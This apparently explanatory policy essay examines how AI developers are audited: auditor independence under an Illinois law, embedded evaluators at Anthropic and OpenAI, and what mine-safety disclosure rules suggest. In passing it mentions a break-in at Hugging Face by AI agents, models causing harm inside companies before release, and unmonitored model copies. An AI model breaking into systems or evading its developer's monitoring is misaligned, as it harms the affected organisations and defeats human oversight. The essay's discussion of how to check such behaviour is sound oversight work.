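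It is hard for an auditor to be independent when the developer chooses and pays it. Financial audits have the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then banned auditors of listed companies from selling their clients most kinds of consulting. The Illinois law bans a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a consultant with large contracts from a developer could audit it.

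An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce the problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories in this group also cut their pollution.

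Illinois could copy much of this, because the Act already makes developers share the state's administrative costs. Rechecking a safety audit would be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, but a second team could repeat some of the auditor's tests.

The Act's fines are small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 36 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. A damaging public report could cost a developer far more than a fine. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and the Act gives victims no new right to sue.

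California chose a voluntary system in 2026, under which developers don't have to hire an assessor or auditor. One new law, which takes effect on 1 January, sets up organisations to assess AI systems and requires them to have expertise and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Another creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported. These laws could help create the expertise that Illinois will need.

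The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

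### Evaluators inside companies

An annual audit may come too late for a technology that changes within months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model can also come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. The paper adds that the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had an interest in this argument because it hoped to do the embedded evaluations itself. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because the problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model.

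Embedded evaluators are outsiders who can follow a model's development from within the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would give safety cases the adversarial review they often lack. For example, if a developer claimed to monitor every copy of a model that its staff use, an evaluator could search for unmonitored copies.

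Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company argued that outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions, because it can't release everything relevant to safety without helping attackers or rivals.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose than METR from a critical report, though it might still do the work honestly.

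On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, because those commitments are weaker than Altman's pledge.

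Evaluators also need a developer's staff to be willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators would spare employees from guessing and make such disputes less likely.

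### What disclosure did for mine safety

Ratings and audits reduce harm only if developers respond to them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. He is not a neutral judge of his own institute's work, and there is much better evidence from American mines.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Congress then required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety violations in those reports. They also had to file a special notice within four business days if inspectors ordered them to deal with an imminent danger. The mine safety regulator had been publishing all of this information online since 2000, but its website got little traffic, and readers had to add up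 an owner's record mine by mine.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines covered by the rule with other mines, before and after it took effect. According to their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, inspectors' citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. These improvements came with a drop of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

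The two groups had followed similar trends for the previous ten years and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. These similarities make it more likely that the disclosure rule caused the change. Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the fall in reported injuries could reflect hidden accidents, but inspectors, not operators, issue the citations.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Share prices fell by a median of 0.2% after a company filed a notice of imminent danger. Mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much when a company filed a notice as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Funds that invest on ethical grounds reacted most.

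AI developers might respond in the same way, particularly Anthropic, now that it has public shareholders. But government inspectors visit mines at least twice a year and apply the same rules to all of them, so a citation means roughly the same thing for every owner. AI has no such inspectors yet. The 13% fall in injuries is also little evidence about disasters, which are too rare to show up in the comparison.

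The Illinois law lacks the most useful part of the mining rule. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. The state's annual summary, due from 2029, will leave out company names, so investors and customers won't be able to use it to compare developers. The law also defines these incidents narrowly, and might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

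A rule modeled more closely on the mining rule would require every listed developer to disclose confirmed break-ins by its agents within four business days and under its own name. Developers could report fewer break-ins by looking less hard for them, so embedded evaluators would need access to the monitoring logs to check the count.
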